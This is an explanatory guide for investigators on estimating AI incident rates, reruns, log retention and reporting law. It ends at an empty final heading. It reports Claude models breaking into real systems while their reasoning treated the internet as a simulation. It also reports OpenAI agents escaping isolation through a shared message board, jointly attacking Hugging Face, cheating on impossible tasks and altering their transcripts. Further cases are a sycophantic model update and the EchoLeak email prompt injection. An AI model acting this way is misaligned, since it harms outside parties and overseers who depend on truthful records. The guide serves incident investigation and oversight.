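# How to judge whether an AI incident was typical or anomalous: baselines and evidence for investigators

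## What does it mean to call an AI incident anomalous?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice that somebody follows, or an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) might delete a company's records. Afterwards the company, the victims, regulators and sometimes a court want to know whether the system normally behaves this way or did something unusual. Companies have an interest in describing an incident as unusual. OpenAI, for example, described outputs at issue in the New York Times's lawsuit against it as "highly anomalous".

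To call an AI incident anomalous is to say that it departs from a baseline, which is the expected frequency of the behaviour. Until somebody has estimated that baseline, calling the incident anomalous expresses little more than surprise.

### The terms

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, adds in its glossary that the loss could have followed "under different conditions or in a different environment". When a chatbot gives advice, the only difference may be who the user is. If it recommends a wrong dose, that is a near miss when the user checks with a pharmacist and an incident when the user swallows the tablets, although the chatbot did the same thing in both cases. An investigator who wants to know how the system behaves therefore counts outputs that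 could cause harm, whether or not they did.

Official definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserve "incident" for actual harm and classify near misses as "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged near harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare these and several legal definitions but leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. To calculate a rate, an investigator has to count each occurrence separately. In a rate per conversation, the same wrong dose given to forty users in forty conversations counts as forty.

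Exposure means the opportunities for the harm to occur, such as conversations for a chatbot, runs for an agent, or miles for a driverless car. Investigators calculate a rate by dividing the number of harmful events by the amount of exposure, which is the denominator. The rate depends on which exposure they count. Ten bad answers in 10,000 conversations about drug doses is a rate of 1 in 1,000. If investigators instead divide the same ten by a million conversations on every subject, the rate drops to 1 in 100,000.

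Context is everything the system had received before it produced the harmful output. It includes the user's messages and the earlier conversation, the operator's standing instructions, any documents that software fetched, the tools the system could use, and the settings it ran with.

### An invented case

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot that handles 500,000 conversations about medicines a month (the case and its figures are invented). A user asks about the blood thinner they take, a drug that slows clotting and can cause dangerous bleeding if someone takes too much. The chatbot tells the user to double the dose. The user does so and needs hospital treatment. The company calls the answer anomalous.

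### One context, many possible outputs

Repeating a question to see whether a bad answer returns usually settles less with a chatbot than with a calculator, because the language model behind the chatbot can answer the same question differently. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it might write next. A setting called temperature affects how the software chooses the next token. At zero, it takes the most likely one. Above zero, as *LLMbench* (2026) puts it in describing a tool for comparing outputs, the model samples from the probabilities, so an unlikely token sometimes comes up and the rest of the answer continues from there.

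This randomness is deliberate. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes it from a smaller, unintended kind that comes from how the system runs and persists even at temperature zero. In the experiments of *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every repeat of a prompt at temperature 0.7 gave a new answer; at zero, roughly 24% of the runs of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, were still distinct. Distinct answers can still agree in substance, as when two replies give the same correct dose in different words.

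So a context fixes a distribution of possible outputs, and a dangerous one may sit far out in its tail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the quantity that matters. Take a context c and let the model produce an output x at random from its distribution given c. A judge h returns 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is not. The risk of that context is then

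P(harm given context) = P( h(x; c) = 1 ), with x sampled from the model given c.

Call this the rate in context. It is how often the system produces the harmful output when it receives that context.

The rate can be very low without being zero. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When the software always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests by mistake. Olmo's low result suggests that the judge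 erred much less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the exact percentages are uncertain. They also concern requests for harmful things, unlike a patient's question about tablets. But in the patient's case too, a single answer, good or bad, reveals very little about the rate.

Real use contains a great many contexts. Weight each one's rate by how often the context comes up, add them all together, and the result is the overall rate, which is how often the harmful output occurs across all relevant real use:

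**overall rate = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(harm given context)**

Claims of anomaly get confused over the product inside the sum, because very different pairs of numbers can have the same product. In each of the following three stories, the invented chatbot gives one dangerous answer a month.

| Where the danger lies | Such conversations a month | Rate in context | Dangerous answers a month |
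|---|---|---|---|
| Any conversation about medicines | 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 |
| Conversations that mention a missed dose | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| Conversations in which the software fetches one faulty leaflet | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

The overall rate is 2 in a million in every row. But if a company asked its chatbot the original question a hundred more times, it would almost certainly get no dangerous answers in the case in the top row, and about fifty in the case in the bottom row.

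Nearly every conversation is unique if described in enough detail, so almost any incident can be said to have happened in a rare context. Saying so is useful only when the investigator groups conversations by features that change how often the behavior occurs. For example, a user's mention of a missed dose may change the rate, while writing on a Tuesday and misspelling "tablet" probably doesn't, though someone would have to check.

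### Four situations that share a name

An incident can be anomalous because the system produced an unlikely output in an ordinary context. The user asked a question that thousands of others ask and got a rare, very bad answer that nothing in the conversation explains. Patching that conversation won't help, because even if this user never gets another such answer, other users will. The remedy has to change the whole distribution of answers. For questions about drug doses, that could mean further training, an independent check on every answer that names a dose, or a rule that refers such questions to a pharmacist.

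An incident can be anomalous because it arose from a rare combination of circumstances, even if the harmful output was likely in those circumstances. A change in phrasing can be enough. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the system. They estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would answer one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million tries, but would answer the worst rewording harmfully 19% of the time. The remedy is to identify the circumstances, remove them or guard against them, and then test similar ones, because a fix for one wording may not work for another.

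Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, have measures that keep these two situations apart. "Behaviour frequency" is the share of queries whose rate in context exceeds some threshold, so it picks up only queries that bring out the behaviour routinely. "Aggregate risk" is the chance that at least one harmful output appears when each of n queries gets a single answer:

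aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ is the rate in context for query 1, and so on. A service can have a behaviour frequency of zero and an aggregate risk close to one. Its operator could then say, truthfully, that no known question reliably produces the dangerous answer, while the answer goes out every week.

An incident may come from a system that had changed or broken. The formula treats its terms as constant, but a new model version, an edited instruction or a failed safety filter can raise the rate in context overnight, and an average hides the jump. For example, a fault that produces a rate of 60 in a million on one day and zero on the other 29 also averages 2 in a million for the month. The remedy is to repair the fault or go back to the earlier version, establish when the trouble began and ended, and trace the people who used the service in between. P(context)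 can also change. If a hospital starts sending its patients to the chatbot, risky questions become more common even though no engineer has changed the system, and going back to an earlier version would not help.

The incident may be ordinary behaviour that had gone unnoticed. Perhaps the chatbot has doubled doses in 1 conversation in 1,000 since its launch, or 500 a month, and this user was the first to be hospitalised and make the connection. The incident is then anomalous only relative to what the company believed. This case has the most expensive remedy: redesigning or withdrawing the feature, warning earlier users, looking for unreported harm, and finding out why the company's own checks missed the problem.

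A spokesperson can call any of these four anomalous without lying, but listeners take that to mean the incident won't recur. None of the four justifies that prediction until someone has applied the remedy.

### The older distinction: common and special causes

Factory engineers faced a version of this problem a century ago. No machine makes two parts exactly alike, so a manager who finds a bad part wants to know whether the machine has gone wrong. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed an answer in *Quality Control* (1927). He called a product "controlled" when its deviations from the average are no larger than chance would produce. Larger deviations are reason to suspect an "assignable" cause, meaning a specific one that an engineer can find. The question "When do Fluctuations Indicate Trouble?" appears on the contents page of the book that followed, Shewhart (1931).

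The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave the two kinds of cause their usual names, common and special. Common causes are part of the system and act all the time, while special causes are specific to some local condition. In an example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), traffic lights make a commute a little longer or shorter every day, which is common-cause variation, while a car crash on the route is a special cause. Engineers usually tell the two apart with control charts, which plot a process over time against limits calculated from its own output.

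The distinction mattered to Deming because it determines who must act. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a manager at a freight company whose terminal had recorded 7,911 cases of shortage and damage in one year. Asked how much of this was the drivers' fault, the manager replied, "All of it", which Deming took as a guarantee that the losses would continue. Deming estimated from personal experience in industry that the system accounts for 85% of trouble. That figure should not be applied to chatbots, but a company that blames every bad answer on a user's odd phrasing is making the same mistake as the freight manager.

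Deming describes two mistakes, adjusting a process that should be left alone and failing to adjust one that needs it. In *Report to Management*, Deming (1972) ranked confusion between common and special causes among the most costly mistakes of administration. Hunter, in *Knowledge of Variation*, calls it "tampering" to treat an ordinary result of the system as though it were special. In the chatbot's case, tampering would be hastily adding an instruction about blood thinners after one random bad answer. The instruction would leave rare bad answers about insulin and every other drug just as likely, and it may disturb answers that were fine.

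Shewhart attributed the variation that remains once a process is under control to "chance causes", and he would leave it to chance. Deming agreed that the worker at the machine should leave it alone, but insisted that management must act on it. A rare AI output in an ordinary context is chance variation in this sense. No user or single conversation is to blame for it, but the people who build and run the system are the ones who can make it rarer.

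Deming accepted that a defective item will occasionally get out despite every care, and that such an "unfortunate freak" does not prove carelessness. But to use this defense, a manufacturer must show from statistical records that it had its process under control and had acted on the causes of trouble. A company that calls an output anomalous without ever having measured how often it occurs does not meet that condition.

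The old distinction between common and special causes fits three of the four situations well. A system that broke is a special cause, while unlikely outputs in ordinary contexts and a bad habit that nobody had noticed are common causes. A likely output in a rare context is harder to classify. It resembles a level crossing on a commute that closes once a month for a freight train. The closure is a common cause because it is part of the system and recurs at a steady rate, but it also has a definite location, so a driver who knows about it can take another road. Because language models are sensitive to wording, they may well have many rare contexts in which a bad output is likely, and an investigator who stops at "common cause" will not look for them.

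### Why one report says so little about frequency

Incidents come to light because somebody was hurt, so they are not a random sample of a system's work, and this distorts the evidence in more than one way.

How surprising a harmful output is depends first on how many outputs the service produces. An output with a probability of one in a million occurs about 100 times a day in a service that produces 100 million outputs a day. Angell and colleagues make the same calculation for a million queries a day and get one harmful output a day on average, though about 37% of days would still have none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. At 100 million outputs a day, that range corresponds to between 1,000 cases a day and one every ten days. In a large service, then, a terrible output is close to what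 one should expect, and its occurrence is consistent with such outputs being either extremely rare or routine.

Between the output and the report stands a second filter. The user has to act on the advice, suffer for it, connect the suffering with the chatbot, and tell someone. Roughly,

expected reports = exposure × overall rate × share of harmful outputs that anyone reports.

The invented company has one report from 500,000 conversations. If every dangerous answer leads to a report, the natural estimate is 1 in 500,000. If only one in a thousand does, the same report points to 1 in 500, or about a thousand dangerous answers that month. Investigators cannot tell which estimate is right from a single report, because the share of dangerous answers that get reported is unknown. Operators' own monitors also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for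 generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitoring software has a fair chance of catching production failures like these, but a wrong dose in fluent, friendly prose is presumably harder to detect. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* likewise states that the cases the monitor collects from the news are probably only a subset of those that occur.

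Selection also shapes which contexts an investigator gets to see. By the rule for conditional probabilities, the share of harmful outputs that come from a given context is

P(context given harm) = P(context) × P(harm given context) ÷ overall rate.

Suppose that 1% of conversations carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of a dangerous answer and the rest carry a risk of one in a million. The risky 1% then produce about 91% of the dangerous answers. An investigator who reruns the incident's context will most likely find a rate near 1 in 1,000, about 90 times the overall rate. That rate is accurate for that context but greatly overstates how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers overall. A company can make the opposite error by quoting its tiny overall rate to a patient whose own question carried a high risk.

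### What the investigator has to find out

For the invented chatbot, the single report establishes that the dangerous answer is possible. The company's word "anomalous" stands or falls with the answers to these questions:

- What exactly had the chatbot received before it gave the advice, and did anyone keep a record of it?
- Given the same context again, many times over, how often does it tell the user to double the dose?
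- Which parts of the context does the advice depend on?
- Across the 500,000 conversations a month, how many contain advice like this, including those that led to no complaint?
- How did this conversation differ from similar ones that ended safely?
- Had the model, its instructions, its documents or its users changed in the weeks before?
- Would another chatbot, or a pharmacist on the telephone, have made the same mistake less often?
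- Do public databases hold similar cases, and did other users of this service come close to the same harm?
- Once all of that is in, how much confidence can a verdict of "typical" or "anomalous" bear?

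## What records does an investigator need?

To rerun the invented chatbot's conversation about blood thinners, an investigator needs records of what the conversation contained, which version of the chatbot answered, and how the company had set it up. To estimate an overall rate, the investigator also needs records of conversations in which nothing went wrong. All of these records can disappear within weeks.

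*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches each possible cause of an incident with the records that would confirm it or rule it out. The framework is for agents, but most of it also applies to a chatbot that looks things up. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake.

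### Where the cause may lie

Ezell and colleagues use the term "system factors" for causes that belong to the AI system and are present every time anyone uses it. These include the training data and human feedback, the training methods, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input and passes its output to tools. A fault in any of them can cause a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

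Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the system, such as how the user phrased the task, which tools worked, and what information came back. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that normally looks up a user's orders before giving advice. When a limit on requests blocks access to the order history, the agent gives generic advice instead.

Cognitive errors are an agent's failures to notice or understand something, choose a sensible action, or carry it out. The term describes observable flaws in the agent's behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind. The system and its context cause these errors, which are the last step before the harm.

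One bad answer can have causes of all three kinds. Suppose the invented chatbot's software had fetched a leaflet for the wrong strength of tablet, the model had overlooked the strength, and the company's code had cut off the leaflet's warning to save space. All three contributed, but the mismatched leaflet may come up twice a month, while the code shortens every leaflet the chatbot uses. After finding a cause, the investigator therefore still has to find out how often it is present.

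### Activity logs

An activity log records everything that went into and came out of each part of the system. For the model, that means the prompts, any outside information, the written reasoning and the final answer. For the scaffolding, it includes what the filters let through and what the tools returned. Ezell and colleagues also want timestamps and identifiers, so that an investigator can match the entries to one another.

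A user's screenshot leaves out the system prompt, the fetched leaflet and the chatbot's memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to the model's input. Perhaps the chatbot noted in the spring that this user takes half a tablet, and the user's doctor changed the prescription in the summer. An investigator who reruns the conversation without that note is testing a different context and may never see the dangerous answer.

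Without the activity log, investigators cannot measure the rate in context, so they cannot tell whether the model gave an unlikely answer to an ordinary question or a likely answer to an unusual one. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, illustrates this problem. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised that they weren't the user's and followed them anyway. They also note that outsiders know little about which emails would trigger the failure, and investigators would need to know this to judge how often it could happen.

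Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, does not always reflect how the model arrived at its output, even though it looks like an explanation. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, after several of its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had said that the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

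That correction changes the judgement of whether the incident was typical. A misconfigured test is rare and engineers can fix it, but a tendency to explain away signs of real harm could appear in other situations. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### System documentation and access

An investigator needs to know which version of a system produced an answer, because the system can change while the product's name stays the same. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, for example, users began to receive excessively flattering replies. An investigator who tested "GPT-4o" without specifying the version could have found a high or low rate of flattery, depending on the day. Ezell and colleagues therefore want every incident report to give the exact model and system version, along with settings such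 as temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices).

They also ask developers to keep a change log for each version, covering training data, feedback, training methods and scaffolding. The log has to be detailed. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the flattery. If the invented company's log has only the entry "routine improvements", an investigator cannot rule out that the chatbot changed shortly before the incident, so an average over the past year may not reflect how it behaved that week.

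To rerun an incident, investigators need the same model version and software environment as well as documents. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers provide access to these on their own premises or through a secure interface when the incident is serious enough. Investigators need to request access early, before the developer retires the model.

### Tool information

Tool records cover each tool's capabilities, the version running, the model's requests, the tool's responses and any errors. They should also capture the tool's state before, during and after the incident, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The activity log contains much of this, but not all. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web browser agent, where snapshots of one session may not show whether somebody had agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

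An investigator needs a copy of the text the tool returned, because a linked document can change. In the invented case, if the publisher corrects the faulty leaflet the morning after the incident, every rerun will fetch the corrected text and the chatbot will give the right dose each time. The company could then conclude in good faith that the original answer was an anomaly, even though half of all conversations that used the old leaflet went wrong. Without a record of what the tool returned, an investigator cannot tell whether the wrong answer was random or a predictable result of the faulty leaflet.

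### How long the records last

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs by default for an initial period and extend that period when an investigation requires it. They report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a patient spent three weeks in hospital and then a month finding a lawyer, logs kept for only 30 days would already be deleted.

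Keeping some records longer than others can also distort a rate. Suppose the invented company keeps ordinary conversations for 30 days and conversations its safety filter flags for two years. In one month the chatbot gives ten dangerous answers in 500,000 conversations. The filter flags 200 conversations, including four of the ten. Three months later only those 200 remain, so an investigator who divides four by 200 gets a rate of 1 in 50, when the true rate was 1 in 50,000. The company has deleted the six dangerous answers the filter missed and the ordinary conversations an investigator would want for comparison.

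Under a zero-retention contract, the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offered such contracts to approved customers, and suggest that strict approval could reduce incidents such as misuse. But vetting customers does little to protect a patient who asks an honest question and gets a wrong answer. If the invented company had bought its model on these terms and kept no logs of its own, the full context would be permanently lost, and investigators would have to base any rerun on the patient's screenshot and guesswork.

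The framework is meant for finding causes, and its list of records does not include a count of exposure, such as the number of conversations in which an incident could have occurred. A company could easily fill this gap by keeping daily totals of conversations, broken down by topic and system version, after deleting the text. These totals reveal almost nothing about any one user, and investigators can use them as the denominator when calculating an incident rate.

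### A case in evidence: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside inquiry into the agents' behaviour by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

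The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Outside investigators seldom see this much. OpenAI first gave this team about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way show how an attack unfolded, but they are weak evidence of how many agents stayed out of it. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because they mentioned the board.

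The investigators also tested how complete their records were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90%, since many had small pieces missing. Any investigator with two overlapping sets of records can make the same check. The agents had also altered some of the transcripts, though only in small ways as far as the investigators could tell.

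Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Instances of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, some of them late, and METR expects that others remain, so the report's finer percentages are best treated as estimates. The attack is beyond doubt because the victim, Hugging Face, kept records too. Its forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

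OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

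Redaction can go much further. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered the pace of research and not an incident, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement at least allowed METR to tell readers about the removal.

### The agents nobody looked at

The collection of transcripts has a more serious limit for anyone asking whether the attack was typical. It covers only agents that used the message board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Depending on the denominator, the same attack yields very different rates:

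- Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.
- Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board at any time in the period, about 58% joined.
- Of all the agents launched, the share is about 3.5% if there were 20,000 and under 1% if there were 80,000.

The figure for the 533 agents is close to a rate in context, and it suggests that taking part in the attack was normal once these agents were working together on the board. The transcripts can help explain why a few agents on the board held back. But they contain nothing about agents that never found the board, so they cannot show how often those agents cheated alone, how many noticed a chance to break the rules but didn't take it, or how they differed from the agents that found the board.

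Agents may be more likely to misbehave when their tasks are impossible. METR reports that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible in this way. Thousands of other agents presumably received impossible tasks too. An investigator needs their transcripts to estimate how much an impossible task raises the chance of misconduct.

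The same problem affects any comparison between models. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model. That share alone doesn't show that the model was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, because if OpenAI had launched nineteen times as many copies of it, the two would have been equally likely to attack.

The agreed scope also left out whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. These accounts make it hard to call the boards a one-off, but they don't show how often the models set them up.

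The investigators also could not run the internal model again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company makes sense for security, but it also prevents the most direct test of whether the model would attack again. Anthropic has since built a test inspired by parts of the attack, but used it on its own models.

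### The access METR wants

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July 2026, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder summarises it, with what the investigators had in the Hugging Face case.

| Access METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
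|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
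| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data and observe the effect | Outside the agreed scope |

Searching the training data is important for judging whether an incident was typical, because training involves huge numbers of runs. If the same behaviour turned up in many of them, a company could hardly call its appearance in July a surprise. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

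METR's inquiry into the Claude break-ins has better terms. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had also begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" for its wider risk assessments. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on the break-ins.

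Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing for the inquiry, its staff assembled material for METR and found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give the rate of such break-ins, because many of those transcripts came from runs with no hacking task and no open internet connection, where this kind of harm could not occur.

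### What the law makes developers keep and report

Legal duties are supposed to apply even when a company would not give investigators access voluntarily. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to someone's health, to national authorities. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or ten days for a death. The provider must also investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so investigators may still be able to rerun the system as it was. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months.

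The invented chatbot would come under these duties only if it counted as high-risk. Article 73 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, so an investigator should check which duties were in force on the day of the incident. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* points out that Article 73 and its draft guidance specify what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate.

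The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. In the final version, from July 2025, the chapter on the most powerful models requires signatories to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and its root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. They must keep the documentation for at least five years, but this is of limited use if the developer deleted the underlying conversation before anyone knew an incident had occurred.

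In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California's law covers catastrophic risks and loss of control, so one patient's overdose would not qualify. A California report consists of the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Internal use matters because, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains, companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release.

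None of these four sets of rules requires a developer to report a rate or a denominator. The Code of Practice comes closest, because its signatories must report patterns from their monitoring that seem connected to the incident, which can include totals of near misses. But a developer could comply by reporting forty near misses without disclosing whether they came from 4,000 conversations or 4 million.

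## Would the system do it again in the same situation?

An investigator who has the records can give the same system the incident's context many times and count how often the harm recurs. This is called a rerun, and it estimates the rate in context. In the invented case, suppose someone at the company typed the patient's question into the chatbot, got a sensible answer and concluded that the bad one was a fluke. That test is almost worthless as evidence because it was a single try, on today's version of the chatbot, without the patient's earlier conversation.

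### Setting up the rerun

The investigator first recreates the system as it was at the time of the incident, with the same model version, system prompt and settings. Lowering the temperature to get more consistent results is a mistake, because it changes the rate the investigator wants to measure. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer service agent with four possible next steps. With everything else unchanged, the agent refuses the customer's request in about 8% of tries at a temperature of 2 and about 0.1% at 0.5.

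A rerun also needs the same context. Hydari and Iqbal identify where variation can enter a system, and for many of these sources the remedy is a frozen copy of the fetched documents, the memory, the list of tools and what the tools returned. Fixing the random seed doesn't help with these, because someone can still edit a web page between runs.

Agents are harder to rerun because the investigator also has to restore the files and databases the agent was working on. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark built on replayed failures, repeat every recorded action and check that each result matches the record byte for byte before continuing. Even a copy that looks perfect can behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated task at 24 points and had a fixed script, with no language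 model, continue from the copies. The saved data matched the original exactly, but the snapshots left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. As a result, the copies departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Saving that position removed every discrepancy. Five copies of the same point always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem.

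The final grade for the task never changed in that experiment, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such slips affect a real model. An investigator who wants a rate needs each tool failure to be as likely as it was originally, but it doesn't have to happen at the same point. Their advice to measure how well a restored copy matches a live run is still sensible, and an investigator can follow it by comparing the copy with a fresh, ordinary run of the same system.

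The investigator has to write down the definition of harm before the first rerun. For the invented chatbot, it could be "any answer that tells this user to take more than the prescribed dose". Otherwise the investigator will end up deciding case by case whether "some people take an extra half tablet" counts, already knowing which decision gives the more interesting number. Labels can still disagree even with a written definition. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), which looks at what agents do after an error interrupts a task, defined a harmful action as a change that the task statement did not allow, yet two sets of labels agreed in only 169 of 200 episodes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) recommends simple rules over judge models wherever the result matters. A simple rule works well for doses because software can compare the number in the answer with the prescription.

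### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Answers can still vary at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds down after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

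A busy service processes many users' requests together in batches, and the software picks the order of its additions to suit the size of the batch. Changing the order slightly changes the results, so the same prompt can produce different tokens alone and in a batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference swaps them, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies changing server load as the main reason that nearly all such services vary. It sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds numerical precision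 and hardware as causes, and notes that users often can't control the hardware.

The answer a patient got may have depended on how many other people were using the service at the time. An investigator who reruns the prompt 300 times on a quiet test server at temperature zero might get the same text every time, but those runs would count as only one observation. The reruns should go through the service at different hours and under realistic load.

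Hardware can also cause more obvious failures. In February 2024, a bug made an OpenAI model produce nonsensical word sequences. OpenAI traced it to calculations that went wrong on certain configurations of graphics processors. Anyone who had rerun those conversations on unaffected machines would have found nothing wrong.

Developers can remove the batch effect by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from doing this, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' own version. With this fix and a recorded seed, an investigator can reproduce a particular answer exactly, which would help if the company disputes that its chatbot wrote it. But to estimate a rate, the investigator has to change the seed on each run, or every run will give the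 same answer.

### From a count to a rate

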